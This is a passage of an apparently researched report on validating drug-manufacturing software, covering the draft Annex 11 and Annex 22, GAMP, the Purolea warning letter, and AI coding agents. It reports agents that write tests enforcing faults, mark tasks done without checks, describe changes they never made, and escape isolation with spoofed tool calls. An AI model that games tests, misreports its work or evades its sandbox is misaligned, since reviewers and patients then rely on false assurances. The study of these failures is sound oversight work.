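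ISPE also thought that tracing through the design of standard and configurable products was unhelpful and usually impossible, because the supplier develops and maintains the design specifications. A laboratory that buys a temperature logger, for example, has no practical way to link its requirement to a module in the supplier's code. ISPE suggested tracing through the design or configuration only where this helps, such as in custom software. This matches how GAMP has always shortened the V for standard products.

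The draft lets a supplier provide the requirements document but expects the company to take ownership of it, approve it and control it. ISPE also objected to this, warning that the company would then have a duplicate that could come to differ from the supplier's version. It proposed that the company instead refer to the supplier's document and check at every change and periodic review that it still applies. This would work if the company can always retrieve the exact version it relied on, including during an inspection.

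ISPE accepted the central demand that requirements critical to quality should be traceable to the activities that verify them. It wrote that companies might verify them by reviewing a design as well as by running a test.

### Still a draft in December 2026

In 2022 the regulators planned to publish the new Annex 11 in June 2026, but reviewing the comments took longer. Sabine Paris (2026) reported in *European GMP Regulations* that, as of an ISPE conference in April, the drafting group had sorted about 2,900 comments but still had to review them in detail. The group expected to finish over the summer. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) gives the fourth quarter of 2026 as the target for sending a final text to the European Commission, which then has to publish it.

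PIC/S (2026) updated the annex on reference samples of medicines in its GMP guide in September, but announced no change to Annex 11. The Commission does not appear to have published a final text of the revised Annex 11 by early December, so companies still have to follow the 2011 version. They can use the draft to see what regulators want, but the wording that ISPE disputes may change.

### Conflict or a difference in paperwork

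For the functions that matter most, the FDA's guidance and the European draft lead to similar work. If the FDA applied CSA to the potency verdict, the company would identify a high risk, write test cases with expected results, include the boundary values, record each result and have someone approve the report, just as it would under the European draft. The draft would add links to the specifications, which a company that writes custom code should want anyway.

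They differ more over minor functions. One of the FDA's examples is a training system that reminds employees of overdue courses. The manufacturer asks a tester to try to bypass the normal process and break the access controls, then writes a summary. A European inspector who read the draft literally could reject that summary as validation evidence because the tester had no approved script. The company might instead use its risk assessment to justify not testing the reminders at all. The draft could therefore, presumably unintentionally, make an informal test count for less than a good argument for not testing.

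The FDA's guidance and the European draft disagree about what counts as evidence, as well as how much paperwork is needed. A company can still comply with both, because the FDA's guidance is nonbinding and allows scripts for any function. One that makes both drugs and devices could follow the European draft everywhere and satisfy the FDA, though it would write some unnecessary scripts. If it followed only the FDA's minimum, it could fall short in Europe.

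An agile team can meet both sets of expectations with one set of records for most of its work by approving its automated tests in the version control system, linking them to current requirements and keeping the logs. Exploratory tests remain difficult. The draft allows alternative practices if the company has proved and documented that they give at least the same level of control. A company could argue that a skilled tester with approved objectives meets this standard, but documenting the proof might take longer than writing a test script.

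## What coding agents do to each link of the chain (2023 to 2026)

In 2023, most AI coding tools worked by autocompletion. A programmer began a function, the tool suggested the next few lines, and the programmer accepted or rejected them. By 2026, a programmer could give a coding agent a requirement and get back code, tests and a report, so people often saw the AI-written code only when the whole change was finished.

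They also see a lot more of it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in April 2026 that AI generates 75 percent of the company's new code, which engineers then approve. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) reports that the share had been 50 percent the previous autumn. In a Stack Overflow survey of 30,000 developers cited by Banerjee and colleagues, about 66 percent used AI assistants or agents to write software, and 73 percent of those, or nearly half of everyone surveyed, did so every day. None of these figures is specific to drug companies.

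Code written by agents is often not good enough to use unchanged. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tests whether a project's maintainers would accept an agent's change. More than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. A change earns points for meeting listed criteria but scores zero if it fails any essential criterion. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch in October 2026, at 45.5 percent. Because changes can earn partial credit, this score is not the share of changes that maintainers would accept.

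### Requirement to code

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, considers current models very good at following long, careful specifications but less good at handling informal requests and unstated constraints. Drug companies may benefit from this strength because they write more specifications than most companies, though an agent can use only the documents it can open, and even a careful specification leaves some things out.

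Suppose a developer at the levothyroxine laboratory asks an agent to add the potency check, rounding to one decimal place and accepting 95.0 to 105.0 percent. The full text of UR-1, which requires halves to round up, is in a document system that the agent can't open. The agent writes the check in Python and stores the result as a decimal number, as a good programmer would, to avoid the binary error at 105.05. But the code doesn't specify how to round halves, so Python's decimal module rounds them to the nearest even digit. That default is sensible in statistics, where always rounding halves up would make averages slightly too high, but here it violates UR-1.

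The agent accurately reports that the function rounds potency to one decimal place using exact decimal arithmetic, which will probably reassure a reviewer. But the developer never considered how to round halves, and the agent left the default in place, so nobody has a recorded decision to question.

Human programmers also fill gaps with unrecorded choices, and the FDA warned about these ad hoc decisions in 2002. But a programmer who spends a day on the potency check may well wonder about halves and ask the laboratory. An agent can make dozens of these choices in a few minutes, and the developer may not know there was anything to ask. Banerjee and colleagues add that AI-generated code typically has no explicit links to the requirements or prompts behind it.

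Some gaps arise because a request doesn't mention everything that needs to change. FrontierCode's thoroughness criteria cover what an agent should infer from the request and the existing code, such as when a bug described in one place also exists in similar code elsewhere. If the laboratory asks for a correction to the potency check, and somebody once copied the rounding function into a stability report, a thorough agent corrects both. The two calculations will disagree if the agent corrects only the potency check.

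### Code to test

The developer next asks the agent to test the check at its boundaries and update the trace matrix. The agent picks the same four inputs as the original T-1, which are good choices. To get the expected result for each input, it runs its new function and writes the output into the test.

| Input to T-1 (percent) | Correct under UR-1 | Agent's code | Expected in the agent's test |
|---|---|---|---|
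| 94.94 | 94.9, reject | 94.9, reject | 94.9, reject |
| 94.95 | 95.0, accept | 95.0, accept | 95.0, accept |
| 105.04 | 105.0, accept | 105.0, accept | 105.0, accept |
| 105.05 | 105.1, reject | 105.0, accept | 105.0, accept |

Only 105.05 can expose the fault. In 94.95, the digit before the final 5 is 9, which is odd, so rounding to even correctly rounds up to 95.0. In 105.05, that digit is 0, which is even, so the value rounds down to 105.0. The test catches this only if its expected verdict comes from UR-1. Here the expected verdict came from the code itself, so the test passes.

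The trace matrix links UR-1 to both functions, then to the rounding function and the limit check, and then to T-1, which passed. A search for requirements without evidence won't list UR-1, and a backward search won't find code without a requirement. Yet the system accepts a batch that UR-1 requires it to reject.

A batch at 105.05 percent is no more dangerous to patients than one at 105.04, but the same sequence could preserve a much worse error. The agent could reuse the old limits of 90 and 110 percent from an earlier version of the code and write a passing test for those too.

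In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured how often models write such circular tests. They took 145 accepted changes from three open-source projects and put small faults into the code, such as a different operator or constant. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed and that some other test could detect. They then gave a language model the old code and the faulty new code, but not the correct version, and had it write tests for the changed lines. The model could revise each test for up to six rounds, until the test passed on the faulty code.

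The researchers then ran each test on both versions.

| Behaviour of the test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on the faulty code, fails on the correct code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fails on the faulty code, passes on the correct code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

The agent's version of T-1 would be in the first row, because it would fail if someone corrected the rounding, and the original T-1 would be in the second. Tests that enforced a fault were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as tests that revealed one. In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call caused an error, and the model wrote a test that expected that error.

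Existing test generators would have discarded every test in the second row. They keep a test only if it passes on the code they receive, so they treat a test that finds a fault as a failed attempt.

These percentages apply to code with a fault that the existing tests missed, so they don't mean that 8 to 17 percent of all model-written tests are wrong. The model was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might recognise more of the faults. That would not help much if the generator still discarded the tests that revealed those faults.

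The bias seems to depend largely on what the model sees. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) cites evidence that a model shown faulty code tends to write expected results that match the fault. For its own tests, the study gave a model the inputs and a plain-language description of the task, but not the code. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) examined that approach on ten real bugs from a Java library. Five models wrote expected results from business requirements alone, and these results agreed more closely with the requirements than with the software. The sample was small, though. The researchers also wrote the requirements themselves after comparing the faulty and corrected code, so the requirements described the right behaviour more exactly than most laboratories' requirements do.

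An agent can also get a passing result by changing the test, or by writing code that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected answers. The available rates mostly measure behaviour related to this, not the behaviour itself. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* tracks the share of attempts that would have passed but score zero for an integrity violation. On FrontierCode tasks, the violation counted is prohibited access to the solution, so the rate would not cover a developer's agent that loosened a test. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation. The reviewers found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. Spoofed calls may be far rarer in ordinary programming, but a company would still be wise to take its test results from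 the test system's log rather than from the agent's account.

### Checks that never happened

A circular test at least runs the code. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, asked how often agents finish without running any check. They analysed 45 working sessions recorded on one Intel developer's computer between April and October 2026. The developer used only GitHub Copilot's agent mode. The researchers divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one instruction by the developer to the next. Of 2,336 episodes, 893 included code changes.

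A program then looked for any check after the last edit. It counted tests, but also compiling the code, running the changed program or opening a page in a browser. It found no check in 224 of the 893 episodes, or 25.1 percent. To estimate the program's errors, one of the researchers examined random samples by hand. The program was right about 25 of 30 episodes that it had labelled unverified and 29 of 30 that it had labelled verified. The corrected estimate is therefore

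0.251 × 25/30 + 0.749 × 1/30 = 0.234,

or 23.4 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 17.1 to 35.7 percent.

The agents also kept to-do lists. They marked 322 items as completed after editing files, and for 186 of them (57.8 percent) they had run no check between the edit and marking the item as completed. This share is probably higher than the one for episodes because an agent may mark several items as completed and then check them together.

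The study could not detect tests that the developer ran by hand outside the agent, so some of the unverified work may have been checked. It was otherwise lenient, counting a check even if it failed or did not exercise the part that had changed. Only 4.5 percent of the checks were formal tests. In 40.3 percent, the agent ran the changed program or something next to it. Running the potency check once with a result of 100 percent would have counted as verification.

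A drug company would normally run its complete tests before installing a new version, however many edits went unchecked in earlier episodes. Still, an agent's "completed" is not evidence that anyone or anything has tested the work. One developer's sessions can't establish how often this happens elsewhere, but Khan and Kumar K S cite a separate study of another agent, in which 10.7 percent of successful attempts at benchmark tasks had problems such as missing verification or blind retries.

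### Result to approval

Someone at the drug company still has to approve the tests. McDowall expects a laboratory system to have 250 to 750 requirements, so an agent that wrote three tests for each would produce 750 to 2,250 tests. A reviewer who spent five minutes comparing each expected result with its requirement would need 63 to 188 hours. At the upper end, that is more than four weeks of full-time work, and the agent could rewrite all the tests after the next change.

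When people wrote the tests, reviewers could more or less keep up. Agents write tests faster, so a company has to hire more reviewers, review a smaller share of the tests, or limit how many its agents produce. The easiest option is to review less while still signing the same number of forms.

Agents' work can receive little review in open-source projects, which don't have to answer to drug inspectors. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) studied 23,247 pull requests by five agents. A pull request is a proposed change with a description for the reviewer. Pull requests whose descriptions broadly matched the code had an average of 0.74 recorded reviews, so at least a quarter of them had none. Maintainers accepted 80 percent of the pull requests in this group. Some maintainers may have read the changes without recording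 a review, but an inspector couldn't confirm that.

A reviewer with little time will probably read the description and skim the code. Gong and colleagues classed 1.7 percent of the agents' descriptions as seriously inconsistent with the change, and the rate ranged from 0.4 percent for Devin to 8.7 percent for GitHub Copilot. Of the 432 partly or wholly inaccurate descriptions they examined by hand, 45.4 percent claimed changes the agent had not made, which was the most common problem. Another 22 percent left out significant changes. Omissions may be worse in a validated system, because nobody will think to retest a change the description doesn't mention.

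The 1.7 percent figure is rough. It comes from a score that compares, for example, the types of file in the description with those the agent edited. In a sample the researchers classified by hand, the score missed nearly half of the misleading descriptions, and about a quarter of those it flagged were not misleading. However, maintainers seemed wary of the flagged pull requests and accepted only 28.3 percent of them.

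Other studies are more favourable to the agents. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports consistently high similarity between agents' descriptions and their code changes. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by agents with 6,618 by people. Agents scored slightly higher than people on similarity when describing individual commits (0.72 against 0.68) and slightly lower when summarising a whole pull request (0.86 against 0.88).

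So most descriptions are probably about right, and a reviewer can use them to find the relevant code, but they are much less useful for approving it. "Rounds halves to even" and "rounds halves up" differ by only a couple of words, so a similarity score would barely distinguish them. The agent's description of the potency check was accurate but omitted the detail that mattered.

Passing the tests is not enough for approval either. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, asked maintainers about changes by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 that had passed the tests of a well-known benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half. Those agents are now old, and they could not revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would. Still, enough of the passing changes were unacceptable that someone had to look at the code.

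The reviewer of the levothyroxine system could find the fault in less than a minute by comparing the last row of T-1 with UR-1. Under GAMP's risk method, the reviewer should check this test among the first, while most alert. The fault is easy to miss if the test is number 1,140 of 2,250 and all of them have passed.

### Change control

Once a company stores an agent's code in its version control system, the code behaves like any other. The potency check gives the same answer to the same input, and a new model release doesn't change it. A company could instead keep the prompt and regenerate the code for each new version. But the same request can take a different path on the next run, as Kainan and Hershman point out, although they did not measure how often. One run might produce code that rounds halves up, and another might produce code that rounds them to even. Each would be a new program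 that needs its own tests, even if the requirement and the prompt had not changed.

The consultant Torres-Rivera (2026), in *Generative AI Can Write The Code, But Who Builds In The Quality?*, warns that drug companies rarely keep versions of their prompts and that suppliers sometimes update models without notice. Some of the examples are language models that analyse data themselves, such as one that interprets stability study results, where an unannounced update could immediately change a result. With agent-written code, the risk comes later, when someone asks for a modification and a different model rewrites more than they intended.

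Circular tests make corrections harder. Suppose a newer model rewrites the potency check and rounds halves up, as UR-1 requires. The agent's old T-1 now fails at 105.05. This looks like a regression to the developer, because a test that had passed for two years has failed after a change. An agent told to make all the tests pass may well put the fault back.

Charoosaei and colleagues followed their fault-enforcing tests through later changes to each project. Between 83 and 91 percent still enforced the fault at the end of the period, and most of the others dropped out because somebody had rewritten the code. Tests by the projects' own developers would have later exposed 36 percent of these faults in SciPy, but only 6 percent in Qiskit and 8 percent in pandas. The researchers could typically follow a test for only four to nine months, far less than the life of a laboratory system.

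Agents' code also changes quickly. Pham and Ghaleb found that 7.33 percent of the functions and classes that agents added were later removed, compared with 4.10 percent for people. The median time to removal was 3 days for agents and 34 for people. Removing a poor function quickly limits the harm it does, but each deletion can leave a trace link to code that no longer exists, and the more code agents write, the more links can break. *ReqToCode* (Schlathölter, 2026) treats this as part of a wider problem, in which requirements, code and tests change in separate tools and no tool flags the links between them that become wrong.

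The next person or agent to change a file may also have no information about the session that produced it. When one of the Intel developer's sessions used a file that an earlier session had changed, the median gap between the sessions was 8.8 days. The later session had the code but not the earlier conversation, so the choice of rounding rule would look like a deliberate part of the design.

### The author of record

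If the agent works through the developer's account, the commit lists the developer as its author, even though the developer may never have read the rounding function. If the agent has its own account, the commit lists the agent, which an inspector cannot interview. Either way, the commit does not normally identify the model, its version, the instructions or the tools.

Kainan and Hershman argue that the usual controls assume a person who "stayed with the change" and can explain it later. When an agent's session ends, there is no such person to ask. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which sells release-management software, and they propose a new kind of record to fill this gap, so they have an interest in making it look serious. But the gap is real. In the levothyroxine example, nobody can tell an inspector why the system rounds halves to even, because the developer asked for rounding, the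 agent used a default and the reviewer approved a passing test.

An audit trail under part 11 shows who changed a record, and the FDA counts application software as a record. The practical choice for author of record is therefore the person who commits the code and signs for it. The company then has someone who can answer for the change, but the signature doesn't show whether that person understands the code or whether they spent five minutes or five hours reading it.

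Human authors are often unavailable too. The programmer who wrote a laboratory's software in 2009 may have retired, probably without leaving an account of how each function came about. An agent's session can leave a much fuller record, with every instruction, edit and command, if the company keeps it. But few companies could put that record into a validation file unedited. Khan and Kumar K S found text that looked like passwords or access keys in 16 of their 45 sessions.

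### Cheap code and custom software

For decades, drug companies have had a good reason to buy configurable products (category 4) instead of commissioning custom software (category 5), which needs the full V and was expensive both to write and to validate. If agents can write custom software cheaply, companies might build more of their own systems and so have more software that needs the most validation.

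The argument depends on costs that agents may not reduce. Let C be the cost of writing custom software and V₅ the cost of validating it. Let P be the price of a product, including its configuration, and V₄ the cost of validating that. Custom software is cheaper if

C + V₅ < P + V₄.

Agents reduce C, but even if C fell to zero, the custom system would be cheaper only if the extra validation, V₅ − V₄, cost less than the product. For a complete laboratory information management system, the extra validation could easily cost more, because the company would have to specify and test thousands of functions that a supplier has already tested for other customers. It would also have to maintain the system for years. For a small chart of potency trends, the extra validation might take a week, while a suitable product could cost thousands of dollars a year.

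We should therefore expect the shift to begin with small tools, which is where Torres-Rivera sees it. The article describes a quality engineer who uses ChatGPT to write a script for reviewing environmental data, a laboratory analyst who builds a tool to flag out-of-specification results, and a manufacturing team with its own dashboard for batch yields. Torres-Rivera says that in most such cases nobody has defined the requirements, documented the intended use or assessed the effect on GxP work. The article gives no figures, and Torres-Rivera runs a firm that specialises in validation. But the examples are plausible, and they suggest a worse problem than the cost comparison does, because a team that skips validation sets V₅ to zero, which nearly always makes custom software look cheaper.

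What the new tools replace also matters. If the analyst used to copy results into a spreadsheet with home-made formulas, the company has exchanged one piece of custom logic for another. The script may be easier to control, because it can go into version control with its tests. GAMP category numbers are only a rough guide to risk.

A company cannot avoid coding agents by buying a product, because suppliers use them too. A new version of a standard package may contain a large amount of code that no person wrote, but the customer sees the same GAMP category and the same short V as before. The customer therefore has more reason to ask how the supplier tested the new parts, and who or what wrote the expected results.

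### Work that people used to skip

One reason to use agents is that people have done this work badly. In a survey of 55 practitioners that Schlathölter cites, 80 percent named cost as the main barrier to traceability. Manufacturers trying to satisfy the FDA still sent it submissions with missing links. A developer with a deadline may put off labelling 40 tests with the right requirement numbers for months, but an agent can label them as part of the coding task. It can also draft a specification for an old system that never had one, or update the design note whenever the function changes.

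Human-written tests are a low standard to beat in some projects. Before generating any tests, Charoosaei and colleagues ran the projects' existing ones against the injected faults. Those tests missed 41 percent of the faults in SciPy, 46 percent in Qiskit and 84 percent in the part of pandas that they studied. Some of the missed faults did not change what the software did, but a model could write tests that detected many of the rest. The model had the large advantage of seeing both the correct and the faulty code, but its tests still show how much the developers had left untested.

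Code reviewed and accepted by people has gaps too. In audits for its benchmark, Cognition often found subtle cases that the original developers had overlooked. In 80 percent of the tasks, the reference solution now differs from the change the project accepted.

For many laboratories, the realistic alternative to an agent's mediocre test is no test. In the levothyroxine system, UR-3, which requires a record of every change to the limits, had none. An agent that searched the matrix could find the gap and write a test that changes a limit and checks the log for the old value, the new value, the user and the time. A reviewer could compare those four items with the requirement in a couple of minutes. This is a clear gain, and it doesn't require trusting the agent's judgement, because the requirement already states what the log must contain.

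The gain is smaller when the agent is told only to complete the matrix. It could then write a test that only checks that the change log page loads. In the study of circular tests, 41 to 70 percent of the generated tests similarly passed whether or not the code contained the fault. Such a test would complete the row for UR-3, but the system might still fail to record a change of the lower limit to 90 percent. The empty cell would have been more useful to the reviewer, because it was a reason to test the log.

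## How regulators and ISPE treat AI in regulated work (2025 to 2026)

Since 2025, regulators and ISPE have published a good deal about AI in drug manufacturing. Nearly all of it concerns AI models that do part of the regulated work, such as deciding whether a vial is defective, and very little covers ordinary software that AI wrote. A company that confuses the two may apply the wrong rules to its software.

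### Models in the process and code from an agent

Suppose the levothyroxine laboratory is considering two projects. In the first, it trains a model to estimate a tablet's potency from the infrared light the tablet reflects. The model learns the formula from thousands of tablets of known strength, so nobody writes it. In the second, a coding agent writes the potency check in Python, and a reviewer can read every line.

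European regulators drafted a new annex to the EU's GMP guide for models like the infrared one. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, published for consultation in July 2025, covers models that gained their function by training on data "rather than being explicitly programmed". It adds to Annex 11 for systems with such models embedded.

The potency check is explicitly programmed, even though the agent wrote it, and no model runs when the laboratory tests a batch. The check therefore falls under Annex 11, like any other custom software, and the agent is a development tool.

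| | Infrared model | Agent-written potency check |
|---|---|---|
| Source of its function | Training on measured tablets | Instructions in the code |
| Does a model run during the test? | Yes | No |
| European text | Annex 11, plus Annex 22 once final | Annex 11 |
| Main evidence | Error rates on a large set of tablets | Correct verdicts at the limits, and a code review |
| Main threat after release | Tablets that differ from the training data | A change to the code or its settings |

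This reading is an inference, because the draft does not mention AI-written code or development tools. Its scope is limited to models with a direct impact on patients, products or data, and its examples are predicting and classifying data. A coding agent affects patients only through code that people can read, test and reject before it is used. An inspector could still argue that having a language model write a release test counts as using it in a critical application. The regulators could settle the point in the final text.

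If an agent writes code that sends each potency result to a language model and asks whether the batch should pass, that model is part of the finished system, and Annex 22 would cover it. Annex 22 would arguably also cover an agent that can change the approved limits in the live database. When the company classifies a system, it should therefore check whether anything in it calls a model, regardless of who wrote the code.

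### What draft Annex 22 asks of a model

The draft accepts only static, deterministic models in critical uses. A static model doesn't learn during use, and a deterministic one always gives the same output for the same input.

Before testing, an expert in the process describes the model's purpose and the inputs it will receive, including rare ones. The expert also sets the acceptance criteria, which may not let the model do worse than the people or system that did the job before. For a model that inspects vials, one measure would be sensitivity, the share of defective vials that it rejects.

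Suppose human inspectors catch 90 percent of defective vials, and the model catches 95 out of 100 in its test. With only 100 defective vials, the 95 percent confidence interval for the model runs from about 89 to 98 percent, so it could still be slightly worse than the inspectors. The draft calls for enough test data to calculate such measures with adequate confidence, both overall and for each subgroup, such as each type of defect. The company also needs to know how well its inspectors perform, which Brian Drapeau, in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (2026), calls "a baseline almost nobody has".

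The draft's strictest rules cover test data. Nobody may use the test data to develop or train the model, and people who have seen the data should stay out of the training. If a company is too small to keep them out, someone who has seen the data may work on the training only alongside a colleague who has not. The draft also advises against using generative AI to produce test data or labels (the correct answers for the test).

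These clauses address what went wrong with the agent's version of T-1, although they do not apply to its potency check. The expected verdict at 105.05 percent was equivalent to a label, and the agent obtained it by running the code under test. Companies could apply the same principle to conventional software by keeping the source of expected results separate from the person or AI agent that writes the code.

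During testing, the system should record which input features led to each decision, so that a reviewer can see whether the model relied on the crack in the glass or on a reflection. Where applicable, it should also log the model's confidence, and the company should consider having the model return "undecided" when confidence is very low. After release, the company controls changes and monitors the model's performance and whether the inputs still resemble those it planned for.

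A company may test a model less if a person makes the final decision. It then has to describe that person's responsibility, monitor their training and consistency, and keep records of the reviews. Depending on the risk, the person may have to check every output.

Reviewers who check every output can still miss a pattern across them. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, by the consultant Sachin Bhandari, describes a drug company whose AI tool rated the risk of deviations, which are departures from approved procedures. The quality team approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. A periodic review then showed that one site, which did packaging, never received a high rating. The tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products. When it didn't find words from its training data, such as "sterile", it rated the deviation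 low or medium, even in some cases where the rating should have been high.

Reviewers of agent-written code face a similar problem. A function that relies on a default rounding rule may look fine on its own, but a search of the whole system might show that the agent left the default in place in 30 calculations.

### The dispute over generative models

The draft excludes generative AI and large language models from its scope and says they "should not be used in critical GMP applications". These models may give different answers to the same question. In non-critical work, qualified people remain responsible for ensuring the outputs are suitable.

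The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025, and EMA (2026) counted about 1,300 comments. Paris reports that one of the most significant themes was opposition to a categorical ban on particular technologies. Many respondents wanted the rules to depend on what a system does, how critical that is and who oversees it. At a meeting with EMA in February 2026, industry associations asked regulators to allow language models even in critical work, within a robust risk-based framework. The regulators said they had no position yet.

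The objection is reasonable, because a deterministic model can be wrong in the same way every time, and drug companies already validate processes that vary. Drapeau gives the example of potency assays that use living cells. Companies control these assays by measuring the variation and setting limits on it.

Even without the ban, a language model could fail several other clauses of the draft. Drapeau points out that a company cannot show its test cases were absent from training data it has never seen. A language model's word probabilities do not measure whether a statement is true, so a confidence threshold may not work. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier can change it without the company noticing.

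EMA is reconsidering whether the text should depend on a model being deterministic. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs its inspectors' working group, said in an interview that the drafters would decide whether it could depend on the model's impact on products and patients instead. *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026) also discusses the many requests for a section on training data and bias. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* describes a workshop that EMA scheduled for 30 June and 1 July 2026 to collect expert advice on guardrails and other controls for generative models.

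In February, EMA expected to publish the annex by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting give early 2027. On 4 November, Bhandari described the annex as still a consultation draft, and no final text appears to have followed by early December. The exclusion of language models is therefore still a proposal, and a company that ignores it breaks no rule in force. However, Annex 11 already applies, and language models are hard to validate under it too.

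GMP Publishing reports that the PIC/S Committee supported setting up an Expert Circle on Artificial Intelligence at its meeting in Istanbul on 2 and 3 November 2026. Expert circles bring together inspectors who specialise in a subject. This one could matter for coding agents, because inspectors will encounter agent-written systems whether or not any annex mentions them.

The FDA has taken a different approach to AI models. According to Drapeau, its draft guidance of January 2025 describes seven steps for assessing whether a model is credible for one defined use. In *Innovating Regulation*, Potter reports from an ISPE conference that the agencies nonetheless issued ten joint principles for AI in drug development in January 2026, and that two FDA employees serve on the group drafting Annex 22.

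### ISPE's guide to AI

ISPE (2025) published its *GAMP Guide: Artificial Intelligence* in July 2025, the same month as the draft annex. The guide is 290 pages, compared with six for the draft. ISPE designed the guide for use alongside the second edition of GAMP 5.

The guide covers AI-enabled computerised systems in all GxP areas, whereas Annex 22 is limited to manufacturing. It applies to standard and configurable products as well as custom systems. It follows the life cycle of an AI-enabled system and sets out what the regulated company does and what it should expect of suppliers, including its own internal teams. ISPE lists monitoring, maintenance and continual improvement during operation among the guide's benefits.

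That emphasis on operation makes sense for the infrared model. If the factory changes the coating on its tablets, the model's estimates may become less accurate even though the software is the same. The potency check would still calculate as before.

ISPE's public description of the guide covers developing and using AI-enabled systems, but does not mention using AI to develop other software. An agent wrote the potency check, but the system the laboratory installs contains no AI, so GAMP 5 itself is the more relevant guide. The potency check is category 5, which calls for the full V-model. GAMP's advice to scale the work to the risk also suggests that an agent needs less scrutiny when it drafts a monthly chart than when it writes a release test.

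### The Purolea warning letter

The FDA's best-known action on AI in drug manufacturing concerned documents at Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a homeopathic drug maker in Livonia, Michigan. FDA investigators inspected the firm from 28 to 30 October 2025 and found insects, filth and leaves in several areas. The firm had released products without testing them for harmful microbes and had not properly tested its ingredients. Its quality unit had not ensured that anyone reviewed batch records before release. Two of its products, labelled for shingles and genital herpes, were unapproved new drugs.

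FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the warning letter of 2 April, addresses the firm's use of AI under a separate heading, "Inappropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing". The firm told the investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents had created its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records.

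The FDA cited section 211.22(c), which covers the quality unit's duty to approve or reject procedures and specifications. A firm may use AI to help write these documents, but it must check that they are accurate and comply with the rules, which Purolea had not done.

The investigators also found that the firm had distributed drugs without process validation, which shows that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. The firm said it had not known of this legal requirement because the AI agent, in the FDA's words, "never told you it was required". Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time the FDA wrote. If it starts again and uses AI for such work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an agent.

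Review alone might not have revealed the missing process validation. Even if every document the agent wrote was accurate, a reviewer who didn't know the rule would have had no reason to look for a missing one. The reviewer needs a separate source for what the file should contain, just as T-1 needs one for its expected results.

Manufacturing Chemist reports that the Purolea warning letter is believed to be the first FDA enforcement action to name AI misuse as a GMP deficiency. Purolea would probably have received a warning letter without the AI, so the case is a weak basis for predicting how the FDA would treat a well-run company. A lawyer quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) said the letter does not mean the agency opposes AI. At the ISPE conference in April, an FDA official summed up its main message as the need for human intervention,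 oversight and ultimate responsibility. Cuddy added that normal GMP still applies. Potter's summary of the discussion is not an official statement by either agency.

The letter does not mention software code or ask the firm to validate the AI agent. The same rule might extend to code, however, because older FDA policy classes application software as records. A program that decides whether a levothyroxine batch passes would then be comparable to a written procedure for the same decision, and the quality unit should approve it whoever drafted it. The FDA has not made this argument about a coding agent, but it could do so without a new regulation.

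### VITAL and the record of an agent's work

Companies are also using agents that do regulated work directly, such as ranking hospitals for a clinical trial. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for validating these agents. Its authors work at AstraZeneca, the chip maker NVIDIA, the clinical research company IQVIA and the University of California, Irvine.

They compared seven groups of existing rules and guides, including part 11, GAMP 5, the FDA's guidance on CSA and draft Annex 22, and rated how fully each covered topics relevant to agents. Coverage was fairly strong for intended use, risk, data, monitoring and change control, but weaker for limits on what an agent may do.

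Burugupalli and colleagues also found a gap in traceability. Many of the documents mention audit trails or logs, but few define how to reconstruct what an agent did between receiving a task and delivering a result, including its plan, the sources and tools it used, and the decisions it left to people. The 18 experts they interviewed warned that a plausible result can hide an earlier mistake. For example, an agent might read a trial's requirements correctly and find the right enrolment history, but rank the hospitals badly because it never passed on their current capacity.

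This gap also matters for coding agents, which the study doesn't cover. The finished T-1 lists "accept" as the expected verdict at 105.05 percent but doesn't record where that verdict came from. With a log of the session, a reviewer could see that the agent ran its own function and copied the answer into the test, and could spot the circularity without recalculating anything.

VITAL also scores risk. It rates an agent's autonomy from 1 to 10, then multiplies this by factors for how hard its actions are to reverse, how hard they are to explain and how they could affect patients:

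R = A × M(reversibility) × M(transparency) × M(patient).

A score from 10 up to 20 is high, and from 20 up to 35 is very high. One of AstraZeneca's systems, which plans and runs studies of how often diseases occur and how doctors treat them, scores 8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 10, at the bottom of the high range.

A coding agent's score under the formula depends heavily on how the company describes the agent's job. An agent that plans and carries out a task has an autonomy rating of 8. Suppose its changes are easy to reverse (1.0) and partly explainable (1.25). If the company treats the effect of writing a potency check as indirect, because others will test the code, the patient factor is 1.25 and the score is 12.5, or high. If it treats the agent's work as safety-critical, because the finished check determines which tablets patients get, the factor is 3 and the score is 30. A further rule then puts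 the agent in the top category, critical.

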